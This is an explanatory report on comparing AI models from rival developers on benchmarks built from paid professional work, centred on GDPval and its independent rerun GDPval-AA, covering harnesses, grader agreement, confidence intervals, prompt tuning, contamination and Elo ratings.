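# Comparing AI models from different developers on the same economically valuable tasks

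## What is being compared when two models take the same test

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. For years most of the tasks were exam questions and coding puzzles, and developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published the scores when they released a model. More recently, several groups have built benchmarks from work that people are paid to produce, such as spreadsheets, legal memos, product animations and price quotes. They give the same tasks to frontier models, the most capable general models available at a given date, and rank the results.

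One reason to compare models on the same tasks is that economic data arrive late. In *GDPval*, a benchmark paper from OpenAI, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so figures on adoption and growth trail what a technology can already do. A direct test can measure capability sooner. A firm choosing between two suppliers also wants to know which one does its kind of work better. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from NIST, the US standards agency, mentions procurement decisions as a use for evaluation reports, but says that consistent practices for such evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

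### What "economically grounded" can mean

The most literal way to ground a test in economic value is to use work that has been paid for. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought most of the 240 projects in *Remote Labor Index* from freelancers who had already done the work. Each project comes with a brief, the input files, a price and the freelancer's finished work. This realism limits the range of work covered. The team excluded work that needs a conversation with the client, physical presence or a long wait for results, along with anything graders could not view in a web browser. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, observe that the remaining projects lean heavily towards multimedia.

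Professionals with an average of 14 years in their occupation created GDPval's tasks, drawing on work they had done. This let the designers decide in advance which occupations to cover, and they chose 44. But the dollar value of a task is an estimate (hours needed times the median wage for the occupation), not an amount that a client paid.

A third approach is to sample from a comprehensive list of the tasks people do at work. The usual list is O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor and updated every quarter. Its 31.0 release has 1,016 occupation titles and 18,838 task statements, with ratings of the tasks' importance, relevance and frequency. Benchmarks that get their tasks elsewhere also use O*NET to classify work. Patwardhan and colleagues used it to identify mostly digital occupations, and their experts matched each request to an O*NET task. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026),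 a benchmark of long professional workflows, defines its industries by reference to O*NET.

A task statement is only a line in a list, so someone has to write a concrete instance of it before a model can be tested. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, did this on the largest scale so far, with 12,078 instances of 6,648 O*NET tasks. Workers with experience in the job rated the models' answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more means usable without edits. Across 41 models, 60% of answers reached 7. The team had first used GPT-4 to keep only tasks on which a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%, and then tested the text-based part of those, so the 60% does not apply to American work as a whole. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) instead turns O*NET tasks into workplace scenarios in which the model has to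 use tools.

Researchers have to choose how to categorize work and which tasks to test. Mazeika and colleagues tried O*NET but found it better suited to long-term occupations than to freelance work, so they used the job categories of Upwork, a freelancing platform. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) sorted existing benchmarks by O*NET category and found little coverage of management and legal work. *JobBench* (2026) rejects economic value as the main criterion and bases its tasks on a survey that asked more than 1,500 workers which duties they would like to give away. A model could therefore lead on one of these suites and trail on another without contradiction.

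### The parts of a score

In an invented example, a chain of bakeries wants one workbook that reconciles twelve monthly sales files with a bank statement, lists every discrepancy and forecasts cash for the next quarter. Model A and model B, from rival developers, each get the same folder of files. A's workbook passes and B's fails. At least eight things went into that result, so it doesn't by itself show that A is the better model.

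The first thing being compared is the model version, which can be unclear because developers sell several variants under similar names and outside companies host the open ones. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes tests of the same open models through different hosts, some of which returned errors or cut answers off before the stated limit. If B's host cut its answer off, the reconciliation might stop in September.

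A score also depends on the harness (often called a scaffold), the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and a loop in which to act. Suppose the harness pastes all twelve files into the model's input at once. A model that loses its place in long inputs will do badly, but it might have done well if the harness had let it open one file at a time. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) writes a score as B(M, H), a function of both model and harness. The harness can have a large effect. Epoch AI reports that changing the harness alone shifted GPT-5's score on one coding benchmark by up to 11 points.

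The prompt also affects the result. B's forecast column may be too narrow and display as a row of hash signs. An instruction to open the finished file and look at it would probably have fixed that. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to render its files as images and check the layout, its win rate against human professionals rose by 5 percentage points. Checking the file also depends on the tools. If B can write the workbook only through a code library, with no spreadsheet program to recalculate it, B may not detect a broken formula.

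The reasoning effort setting controls how much computation a model uses before it answers or acts. GPT-5 and o3 both did better on GDPval at higher effort, so comparing one model on "high" with another on its default partly measures the effect of the setting. The setting can also fail without warning. Epoch AI found that one host never received the effort level for an open OpenAI model, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

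The budget limits time, steps, tokens or money. B may have reconciled everything correctly but run out of time before the forecast. Brand and Burnham report that the first Remote Labor Index evaluations gave models one hour in total, for projects that took the freelancers 29 hours on average.

The last two parts, the task suite and the grader, belong to the test. The mix of file types in the suite affects which model leads. In GDPval, GPT-5 did better on pure text, while Claude Opus 4.1 did better on files such as PDFs and slide decks. If the bakery had sent typed notes instead of spreadsheets, B might have won. The choice of grader matters too. An accountant may care about the totals and overlook poor formatting, while a restaurant manager may do the reverse. An AI judge, a model that grades other models' work, might follow a checklist and give B most of the points for a workbook that no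 client would accept. Mazeika and colleagues found this problem with checklists in their own trials, so they instead asked people whether a reasonable client would accept the deliverable.

Prompt, tools, effort and budget are together called elicitation, the attempt to bring out what a model can do. Zhang and colleagues want every published score to come with a "harness card" that discloses most of this, including the retry rules and the point at which a human must approve an action. This is sensible, because without something like it, a reader who sees A ranked above B can't tell which of the eight parts caused the difference.

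### Three questions that look like one

People bring different questions to a league table, and the same table can't answer all of them.

A researcher who wants to know which model is better under equal conditions can give every model the same harness, prompt and budget, which Zhang and colleagues call a locked-harness protocol. Epoch AI also recommends a standard harness, partly because tailoring one to each model encourages people to tune it until the score goes up. However, any harness suits some models better than others, and even "the same budget" is ambiguous, since equal dollars buy more tokens from the cheaper model. A more thorough option, which costs at least twice as much to run as a single harness, is to test several models under several harnesses and see whether the ranking holds. Zhang and colleagues call this a factorial protocol and give two models under two harnesses as the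 minimum.

A buyer wants to know which developer's product does better work, so a fair test for a buyer includes whatever software the developer ships around the model. Patwardhan and colleagues did something close to this when they ran Claude through Anthropic's own interface, to include its file-creation feature, and gave OpenAI's models web search and a code interpreter. A win for Claude in that set-up is useful to someone choosing a subscription, but it is much weaker evidence about the underlying models, because the file-creation feature may explain the win.

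Someone worried about what AI could soon do to jobs or security wants to know the best a model can achieve. Measuring that requires generous budgets, the strongest harness available, and keeping the best result. For its index of capabilities, Epoch AI keeps each model's highest score on a benchmark across effort settings and hosts. But scores are noisy, so a model tested under six settings will tend to have a higher best score than an equally good model tested under one.

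The answers can differ even when no one has made a mistake. On the bakery's folder, model A could win when both models run in the same harness, B's product could win because its developer has built a good spreadsheet tool, and A could win again at maximum effort, for twenty times the price.

### When a gap is larger than luck

No benchmark contains all the work there is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests treating the tasks as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar tasks. A second draw would give a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures how much scores typically vary from draw to draw. When a model passes a share p of n tasks, the standard error is

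√( p(1 − p) / n )

and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. An interval built this way will contain the true value about 95 times in 100.

Suppose A and B each attempt 200 tasks. A passes 116 (58%) and B passes 100 (50%). The formula gives each a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 5.0 points. A's 8-point lead therefore has an interval from −1.7 to +17.7 points, which includes zero, so on this calculation the lead could be luck.

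That calculation throws something away, because it would be the same if A and B had attempted different tasks. They attempted the same ones, and the results line up like this:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 88 | 28 |
| **A fails** | 12 | 72 |

The two models did equally well or equally badly on 160 of the 200 tasks, so only the other 40 help show which is better. A passed 28 of those and B passed 12. A paired comparison scores each task +1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes and 0 otherwise. The average is still 8 points, but its standard error is now 3.1 and the interval runs from +1.9 to +14.1, which excludes zero. The same deliverables and grades now support the claim that A is ahead on this kind of task, in this harness. Miller calls the gain in precision "free", since it needs no new runs, but it does require the task-by-task results, which many league tables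 leave out.

Pairing results by task reduces the error in a comparison more when the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small models on 1,497 exam questions, and pairing cut the standard error of a difference only from about 1.6 points to 1.3. Pairing also needs enough shared tasks. Mertens and colleagues gave each instance to just 5 of their 41 models. If they chose the models at random, any two would share about 150 of the 12,078 instances, so the data set is much better for studying models in general than for comparing two of them.

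The simple formula is too optimistic, partly because it assumes that tasks are independent. Often they aren't: ten tasks about the same company's accounts give an evaluator less information than ten tasks about ten companies. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions shared a passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Repeated gradings don't count as new tasks either. GDPval collected 1,980 comparisons for each model, but these were nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks. Results also vary from run to run. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for this kind of analysis, warns that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Running each task several times and averaging the results reduces this variation, but it doesn't make up for a limited number of tasks.

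The standard error formula doesn't work when a model's pass rate is near zero, so very hard benchmarks need other methods. For example, a model that passes none of 200 tasks gets a standard error of zero, as if it were certain to fail every future task.

Readers of a league table compare every row with every other, and each added comparison raises the chance of finding a false difference. Four models make six pairs. In a simulation by Mandujano Reyes, four equally good models produced at least one "significant" difference 19% of the time, compared with the 5% expected for a single comparison at the usual threshold. In the real exam data, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correcting for the number of comparisons, and 3 did afterward. This report later covers how many tasks it takes to separate two models of similar strength, and how to calculate Elo ratings, which some benchmarks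 fit to head-to-head comparisons instead of counting passes.

All of this deals with luck in the tasks and the answers, so it can't reveal whether the harness happens to suit A. With enough tasks, A could beat B by much more than chance would explain in one harness and lose to it just as clearly in another.

### Keeping the test still

A release trajectory plots the scores of one developer's successive models against their release dates. It shows how fast the developer is improving and whether a rival is catching up. A single comparison only requires A and B to take the same test this month, but a trajectory also requires last year's and next year's models to take it, which is harder to arrange.

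A benchmark's tasks may change over time. Agents' Last Exam is a "living benchmark" whose pool of tasks grows as new industries join, so scores from this year's pool and last year's are not directly comparable. Tasks can also change while their wording stays the same. More than half of GDPval's tasks involve research on the live web, according to Brand and Burnham, who found two public tasks that relied on pages no longer available. About 5% are set at a time that has since passed. One of these requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model that attempts it now can look up what happened.

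The Remote Labor Index evaluated Claude Opus 4.5 with a considerably longer time limit and more installed software than earlier models had, so any improvement over those models reflects both a better model and better working conditions. Keeping the old harness would have held the newer model back. The usual way to separate the two effects is to rerun some older models under the new conditions and see how far their scores move. This takes money and access to old models, which developers eventually withdraw.

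A test can also become less useful as new models are released. Contamination, a model's exposure to test tasks or answers, favours later releases because their training data may include a benchmark that did not exist when earlier models were trained. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private for this reason. Saturation occurs when top scores are so high that the test no longer separates the models, and a trajectory then flattens even if the models keep improving. In Epoch AI's podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, one speaker estimated that most benchmarks last months, and the really good ones perhaps a year or two. At that rate, a single fixed test will cover only a handful of any developer's releases.

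## GDPval: OpenAI tests its own and rival models on professional work

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025. In the launch post, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), OpenAI says it aims to track "how well our models and others perform" on economically valuable work. OpenAI designed the test, recruited the graders and ran the models, and it sells four of the seven models it first compared. The details of the method therefore matter more than they would if an outsider had run the test.

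### How OpenAI chose the work

Patwardhan and colleagues chose the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024, from real estate at 13.8% to information at 5.4%. Together these sectors make up about three-quarters of GDP. Within each sector, they selected the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They had GPT-4o label each O*NET task as digital or not, weighted the tasks by importance, relevance and frequency, and counted an occupation as mostly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the weighted total. Retail trade supplied only four occupations, so the total is 44. People in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

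GDPval's occupations include software developers, lawyers and accountants, but also registered nurses, pharmacists, concierges and police supervisors. Every occupation has the same number of tasks. General and operations managers earn $477 billion a year in total and concierges earn $1.8 billion, but each occupation has five of the 220 tasks used for the launch scores. A GDPval score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that a model can do half of the work in these occupations.

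The experts who wrote the tasks needed at least four years in their occupation and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. Fewer than one applicant in ten got through. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the deliverable the expert produced. In an example from Patwardhan and colleagues' conference poster, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn a list of steps and screenshots into a branded PDF guide to making reservations. In another public task, an account manager has a price list for medical equipment and must prepare a quote that meets World Health Organization standards, which the model has to find online.

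OpenAI's models screened the submissions for obvious faults, and then human reviewers sent them back for revision. Each task had at least three human reviews, and five on average. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published the prompts and reference files for 220 of them, which it calls the gold subset. The launch scores come from this subset.

The usually cited figure of about seven hours of professional work per GDPval task is an average raised by a few very long tasks. The median is four hours in the full set and five in the gold subset, and the longest task took 605 hours. Patwardhan and colleagues give two averages for the gold subset, 404 minutes (6.7 hours) in their cost analysis and 9.5 hours in their task summary. The experts reported their own times and other people in the occupation checked them, so the evidence doesn't support an estimate more precise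 than "about a day's work".

### Blind comparison with a professional's file

The graders work in the same occupation as the person who wrote the task. A grader reads the request and the reference files, ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables and explains the ranking in writing. Comparisons took more than an hour on average. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the grader rated the model's deliverable at least as good as the professional's.

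The headline figures therefore compare two rival models only indirectly, through the same professional's work. If model A matches the professional more often than model B, graders would probably prefer A's files to B's in a direct comparison, though not necessarily. A might produce many files that are slightly better than the professional's and some terrible ones, while B's are nearly always slightly worse.

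The 1,980 comparisons per model come from three attempts at each of the 220 tasks, with three people grading each attempt. The precision of a model's rate depends on how similar the nine grades for each task are. For a model with a rate of 47.6%, the standard error is somewhere between 1.1 points, if all 1,980 comparisons were independent, and 3.4 points, if the nine grades for each task were always identical. Each occupation has only five tasks, so the published win rates by occupation are very unreliable.

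The graders often disagreed with each other. To measure this, Patwardhan and colleagues score a loss for the model as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a win as 1, and define the agreement between two graders of the same deliverable as

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

where H₁ and H₂ are their scores. A win and a tie count as half agreement. The average over all the models was 71%.

That agreement rate should be compared with the rate expected by chance. Ignoring ties, two graders who voted at random without looking at the files would agree 50% of the time if each picked the model half the time. If each picked it only 12.5% of the time, which is GPT-4o's win rate, they would agree 78% of the time, because both would usually choose the human. Some of the agreement on weak models can therefore be expected by chance. The team found that agreement was highest for the less capable models, so graders agree less about the strong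 ones, which are the models most readers want ranked.

OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with the human graders 66% of the time, five percentage points less often than they agreed with each other. It did worse at grading the more capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect to earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own output. OpenAI marks 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable by the automated grader, partly because it has no internet access and can run only Python. OpenAI still recommends grading by human experts, who produced the launch figures. GDPval-AA, an independent rerun covered in the next section, uses AI judges throughout.

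Work that lost to the professional's could still be useful. When OpenAI asked other experts to review the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 3% of its deliverables catastrophic (dangerously wrong or insulting to a customer, for example) and about 26% bad. In 23% of cases they disagreed with the first grader and preferred the model's version. The remaining deliverables, roughly half, were acceptable but weaker than the human's. The win-or-tie rate doesn't count such work as a success, so a buyer who only needs adequate work could rank the models differently.

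### The launch results

The first comparison covered four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, o4-mini, o3 and GPT-5), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win-or-tie rate, at 47.6%. All seven models have since had several successors.

The graders' written reasons help explain the ranking. Claude did especially well on document formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't followed the instructions. Since graders gave one overall judgment, the ranking depends on how much weight they gave to formatting compared with following instructions. A firm that reformats everything in its own template might have found GPT-5 the better choice.

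Patwardhan and colleagues also worked out what a win rate is worth in time. Suppose a professional lets the model try a task once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the time the model takes, R is the time for the review, w is the model's win rate and H is the time the professional would need alone. In the gold subset H averages 404 minutes and R averages 109. GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster than a person, so M is about 4.5 minutes, and the analysis uses a win rate of 39%. This gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. The professional finishes 1.12 times faster with GPT-5 than without it, which is a long way from 90.

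By the same formula, a model has to win about 28% of the time before trying it saves time. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have slowed the professional down. Above the break-even point, each percentage point by which one model's win rate exceeds another's saves about four minutes per task. The formula ignores the damage that catastrophic mistakes can do. It also assumes that the professional holds the model's work to the standard of the human deliverable, which the regrading of GPT-5's losses suggests is too strict. OpenAI couldn't get cost estimates for Claude, Gemini or Grok, so the paper can't show whose model saves the most money.

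### Different conditions for different developers

OpenAI gave its own models web search, a code interpreter and many software libraries. It also installed extras such as the LibreOffice office suite and told the models in the prompt that these were available. Claude ran in Anthropic's web product, with whatever tools that product offered at the time. Brand and Burnham consider it reasonable to match what web app users get, but think that coding agents such as Codex or Claude Code might have done better.

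They also point out that OpenAI gave no details of how it ran Gemini and Grok. According to Patwardhan and colleagues, these two models often promised a file and didn't deliver it, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format. A good model would fail in the same way in a harness that had trouble reading or writing files. The low scores may well be deserved, but without knowing the set-up, a reader can't tell whether the models were weak or lacked a tool they needed.

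The blinding was also imperfect. OpenAI removed model names from the filenames but didn't change the style or content of the files. Its own models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. Graders who could tell that a file came from an AI might have marked it down, which would lower every model's score without changing the ranking. They might also have recognised which company's AI it was and favoured one company, which would change the ranking. The paper has no estimate of how often graders guessed correctly, so the size of either effect is unknown.

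OpenAI published a result in which a competitor beat its best model, which is good evidence that it didn't rig the test to put itself on top. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI's greater familiarity with its own models didn't bias the many small decisions it made. The paper's wording is one small example. GPT-5 led on only one type of output, pure text, which Patwardhan and colleagues described in the first version of the paper as "more of a measure of pure textual intelligence". They removed the phrase from a later version. It had no effect on the scores, but it encouraged readers to see GPT-5's strength as the more fundamental one.

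The paper also went through peer review for ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference, but figures that OpenAI has since published in product announcements have not been peer reviewed.

### A better prompt for one model

Because many of GPT-5's failures were obvious formatting errors, the team wrote a prompt to prevent them. The prompt required the model to view its files as images to check their layout, compare them with the instructions, write programs to look for blank pages, and repeat the process until nothing was wrong. It also banned certain characters and emojis, recommended fonts, and limited the covering message to four sentences.

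With the prompt, GPT-5 visually inspected its deliverables in 97% of runs, up from 15%. Black squares, which had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. The prompt produced the 5-point rise in win rate mentioned earlier. In the same experiments, the team also let the model fetch web pages from its working environment and had GPT-5 pick the best of four attempts.

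As Patwardhan and colleagues say, the prompt "applies generally" and isn't fitted to any particular question, but it is fitted to GPT-5. Most of the mandatory checks deal with layout, which was GPT-5's main weakness. A prompt written with the same care for Claude would probably have included more about rereading the request, since that is where Claude lost most often. Nobody reported trying one, so we can't know how many points it would have added.

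Suppose two models each score 45% with an ordinary prompt and 50% with a prompt written for that model. If the evaluator writes such a prompt only for its own model, that model leads by 5 points. Adding tasks or graders wouldn't remove this lead.

The imbalance could arise without bad faith, because an evaluator notices its own model's failures first and knows best how to fix them. To OpenAI's credit, the paper reports the prompt's effect as a separate experiment. Claude's score may also include some tuning, because a developer's web product comes with instructions and file tools that the developer has worked on. A fairer comparison would put equal effort into tuning each developer's model, or publish tuned and untuned scores for all of them.

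In another experiment, the team cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, on average, by leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the reference files. GPT-5 performed worse with the shorter prompts. The experiment again tested only GPT-5, so it can't show whether a rival model would perform better on the vague requests common in offices.

### OpenAI's later figures

Scores rose quickly after the launch. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), published in April, contains the last OpenAI release table that gives win-or-tie rates for several developers' models.

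| Published | Win-or-tie rates | Disclosed about the run |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1 47.6% | 220 public tasks, three attempts each, three expert graders per attempt |
| February 2026, Brand and Burnham | GPT-5.2 Pro 74%, GPT-5.2 71% | Number of graders not stated |
| April 2026, OpenAI | GPT-5.5 84.9%, GPT-5.4 83.0%, GPT-5.5 Pro 82.3%, GPT-5.4 Pro 82.0%, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3% | GPT models at "xhigh" effort in a research environment; nothing on the graders or on how rivals ran |

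OpenAI reported all six April figures itself. Its announcement doesn't identify the graders, give their number, describe the prompts or specify whether Claude still ran through Anthropic's web product, so readers have to assume that OpenAI used the same method as at launch.

GPT-5.5 led Claude Opus 4.7 by 4.6 points, slightly less than the 5 points that GPT-5 gained from one prompt. A prompt could help a newer model less if it makes fewer formatting errors, but a little tuning might still be enough to produce a gap of this size. Chance could also explain the gap. If the April scores come from the same 220 tasks and each task counts as one result, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −2.5 to +11.7 points. Repeated gradings and task-by-task pairing would narrow the interval, but OpenAI hasn't published what an outsider would need to do the pairing. Oddly, both of OpenAI's Pro versions,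 which it sells for harder work, scored below the standard ones.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's 17.6-point deficit is too large to be due to chance. Part of it could still come from the setup, since OpenAI has disclosed little about how it runs Google's models.

The gap between two models also depends on whether ties count. Brand and Burnham break GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% into 60% wins and 14% ties, and GPT-5.2's 71% into 50% wins and 21% ties. The Pro version leads by 3 points if ties count and by 10 if they don't. Brand and Burnham prefer to count ties, because on some tasks there may be little room to improve on the professional's work. The chart on Epoch AI's GDPval page shows only wins unless the reader selects the measure that includes ties.

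OpenAI left the original GDPval out of the tables for its next launches. The tables in *GPT‑5.6* (2026) list the independent GDPval-AA instead, and those in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) list neither version. Saturation is a plausible reason, since Brand and Burnham already considered GDPval the closest to saturated of the three benchmarks they reviewed when its top score was 74%.

In November 2026 OpenAI reported results on GDPval v2, an internal successor to GDPval with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 5.3 points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol. The article doesn't include rivals' scores or the starting scores behind these gains, so the gains can't be placed on the original GDPval scale or used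 to compare developers.

OpenAI still uses the original tasks internally. *The demand for frontier intelligence*, which it published in December 2026, sorts them by business department and measures how much GPT-5.6 improved on GPT-5.5 in each. Departments with larger gains tended to shift more of their requests to the most capable models, with a correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments. This check is useful because it compares benchmark scores with what customers did. But with only 19 data points, the 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so the relationship could be fairly strong or absent.

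### A trend in one company's releases

The abstract of the GDPval paper says that the performance of frontier models is improving "roughly linearly over time", but the chart behind this claim shows only OpenAI's models. At launch OpenAI had tested just one model from each of the other developers, which isn't enough to measure a trend. The finding therefore doesn't show how fast Anthropic, Google or xAI were improving or whether any of them was catching up.

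The evidence of a trend is thin even for OpenAI's models. The cost analysis gives win rates of 12.5% for GPT-4o, 29.1% for o4-mini, 35.2% for o3 and 39.0% for GPT-5. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, o3 and o4-mini on the same day in April 2025, and GPT-5 that August, so the four models cover only three dates. The rate rose by about 2 points a month from GPT-4o to o3, and by about 1 point a month from o3 to GPT-5. Each score has an error of two or three points, so the data fit both a straight line and a curve that is flattening out.

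Anthropic's best reported score rose from 47.6% with Claude Opus 4.1 to 80.3% with Claude Opus 4.7 in the April 2026 table. Much of this is probably real improvement, but some could come from differences in how Claude was run, who the graders were or what instructions they received. The published information doesn't show how much. Rerunning Opus 4.1 alongside Opus 4.7 would have settled the question.

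Contamination could also have raised the scores in the April table, because the 220 prompts have been public since September 2025, but there is no evidence that it did. If OpenAI reported results on both the public prompts and the 1,100 unpublished tasks, readers could compare them to check.

A win rate also can't keep rising in a straight line, because it can't exceed 100%. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that evaluators could replace the professional's deliverable with a stronger model's. Scores would then have room to rise again, but they wouldn't be comparable with the earlier ones. For example, a model that beats a professional 60% of the time would have the same score as a later model that beats GPT-5.5 60% of the time, even though their abilities are very different.

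### Web pages and hindsight

Brand and Burnham found the two GDPval tasks with dead web sources by trying every link in all 220 public tasks. Other tasks may also be missing information they need, because a page can still load after that information is gone.

Dead links make the test harder for later models, but hindsight helps them on the roughly 5% of tasks that are set in the past. The professional who wrote the comparison file for such a task had to forecast what would happen, so a grader may well prefer the report of a model that could look it up.

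If hindsight turned 5% of the 220 tasks, or 11, from losses into wins, a model's rate would rise by 5 points. Losing both tasks with dead links would lower it by about 1 point. These effects are far too small to explain the climb from 47.6% to 84.9%. They could matter when two models are a few points apart and OpenAI tested them months apart, but the April table doesn't give the dates of the runs.

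Web access also complicates comparisons between developers, because their search tools may differ. If one tool finds the right WHO standard and another returns an outdated summary, the effect will appear in the table as a difference between models.

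## GDPval-AA: the same tasks with one harness and AI judges

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes the results, reruns GDPval's 220 public tasks with every model in the same software and calls the rerun GDPval-AA. OpenAI's own GDPval tables don't show how OpenAI ran its competitors' models. In GDPval-AA, AI judges replace the professional graders and compare two models' deliverables directly, whereas OpenAI's graders compared each model's file with a professional's. The company can cover many models because no expert has to spend an hour on each comparison. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a wiki article, reproduces part of a July 2026 list with more than 300 entries, some of which are the same model at different effort settings.

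### One set of tools and limits

The harness is Stirrup, open-source software that Artificial Analysis released in December 2025, on the same day as GDPval-AA. According to the launch post, Artificial Analysis' *Stirrup* (2025), it lets models direct their own workflow and borrows practices from agents such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

Each task starts on a fresh virtual Linux computer with the reference files and many preinstalled programs. Artificial Analysis provides six tools for running commands, searching the web, reading a web page, viewing an image, submitting files and abandoning the task. The model has up to 250 turns, where a turn is one message plus any tool calls in it. When the work fills more than 70% of the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), Stirrup has the model summarize its progress and clears the earlier turns. Every model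 attempts each task once.

These rules remove most of the differences in prompt, tools and budget that complicate OpenAI's comparison. Reasoning effort still varies, but the leaderboard lists each effort setting as a separate row. The same harness can also affect two models differently. A model that can't process images doesn't get the image viewer, so it can't look at a finished slide, and a model with a small context window has to summarise more often. Claude had the file-creation feature of Anthropic's web product in OpenAI's test, but doesn't have it in GDPval-AA. GDPval-AA is therefore better suited to comparing models under equal conditions than to choosing between subscriptions. The section on Agents' Last Exam covers the arguments for and against using one harness for all models.

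### How votes become ratings

For each comparison, a judge gets the request, the reference files and two submissions labelled A and B at random. The judge receives documents as both text and images, and picks the submission that better answers the request or calls a tie. Artificial Analysis first spreads the comparisons evenly over tasks, judges and opponents. It then concentrates on pairs of models with similar ratings, because a highly predictable result adds little information.

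The votes become Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. Each model has a rating R, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model is expected to win 50% of comparisons against a model with the same rating, 64% with a 100-point lead and 91% with a 400-point lead. Chess organisations update ratings after players' games, but Artificial Analysis fits all the ratings together. It chooses the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side.

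Adding 200 points to every rating would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the votes determine only the differences between ratings. Artificial Analysis therefore sets one model's rating by hand and calculates the others relative to it. This anchor is currently DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at maximum effort, with a rating of 1600.

The published ratings used to follow the formula exactly. In an archived leaderboard from 3 June 2026, Artificial Analysis rated Claude Opus 4.8 at 1890 and GPT-5.5 at 1769. The formula turns that 121-point gap into a 67% chance of winning, the same figure that systems-analysis.ru gives. In September 2026 the company switched to a method called Crowd-BT, which allows for judges' mistakes. In the usual form of this method, a judge picks the better submission with probability η, so

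P(the judge picks A) = ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p)

where p comes from the Elo formula. The Elo formula still gives the chance that A's work is better, but the votes will be closer to an even split. If η were 0.9, for example, a 136-point gap would mean that A's work is better 69% of the time and gets 65% of the votes. The old method would have turned the same votes into a gap of only 107 points. The new method therefore stretches the scale, and the percentages below, which use the Elo formula, are expected wins before judges' mistakes.

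### No clear leader in November 2026

These rows come from the leaderboard on the page for Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* as it stood on 26 November 2026.

| Place | Model and setting | Developer | Rating (95% interval) | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 5.5 (max, default fallback) | Anthropic | 1866 (±26) | September |
| 2 | Muse Wonder Full (max) | Meta | 1857 (±25) | October |
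| 3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 1856 (±27) | October |
| 4 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (max, default fallback) | Anthropic | 1838 (±23) | September |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh, default fallback) | Anthropic | 1836 (±22) | September |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5.2 (max, default fallback) | Anthropic | 1830 (±27) | November |
| 7 | Qwen4 Max | Alibaba | 1809 (±24) | November |
| 14 | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Google | 1733 (±24) | October |
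| 15 | Claude Opus 5 (max) | Anthropic | 1730 (±18) | July |

Claude Opus 5.5 leads Muse Wonder Full by 9 points, which means it should win about 51% of their comparisons. If the two models' errors are independent, the margin of error for the gap is the square root of 26² + 25², or about 36 points. The true gap could therefore be anywhere from 27 points in Meta's favour to 45 in Anthropic's, which would give Claude a win rate between 46% and 56%. The errors aren't quite independent, because the models share opponents and an anchor, but a better calculation is unlikely to show a clear lead.

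By the same test, rows two through six are not clearly behind the first. Qwen4 Max is the first model that is clearly behind, trailing by 57 points with a margin of error of 35. The top six rows are better read as a tie among three developers than as a ranking. No OpenAI model appears in the first 15 rows, although one of the three judges is an OpenAI model.

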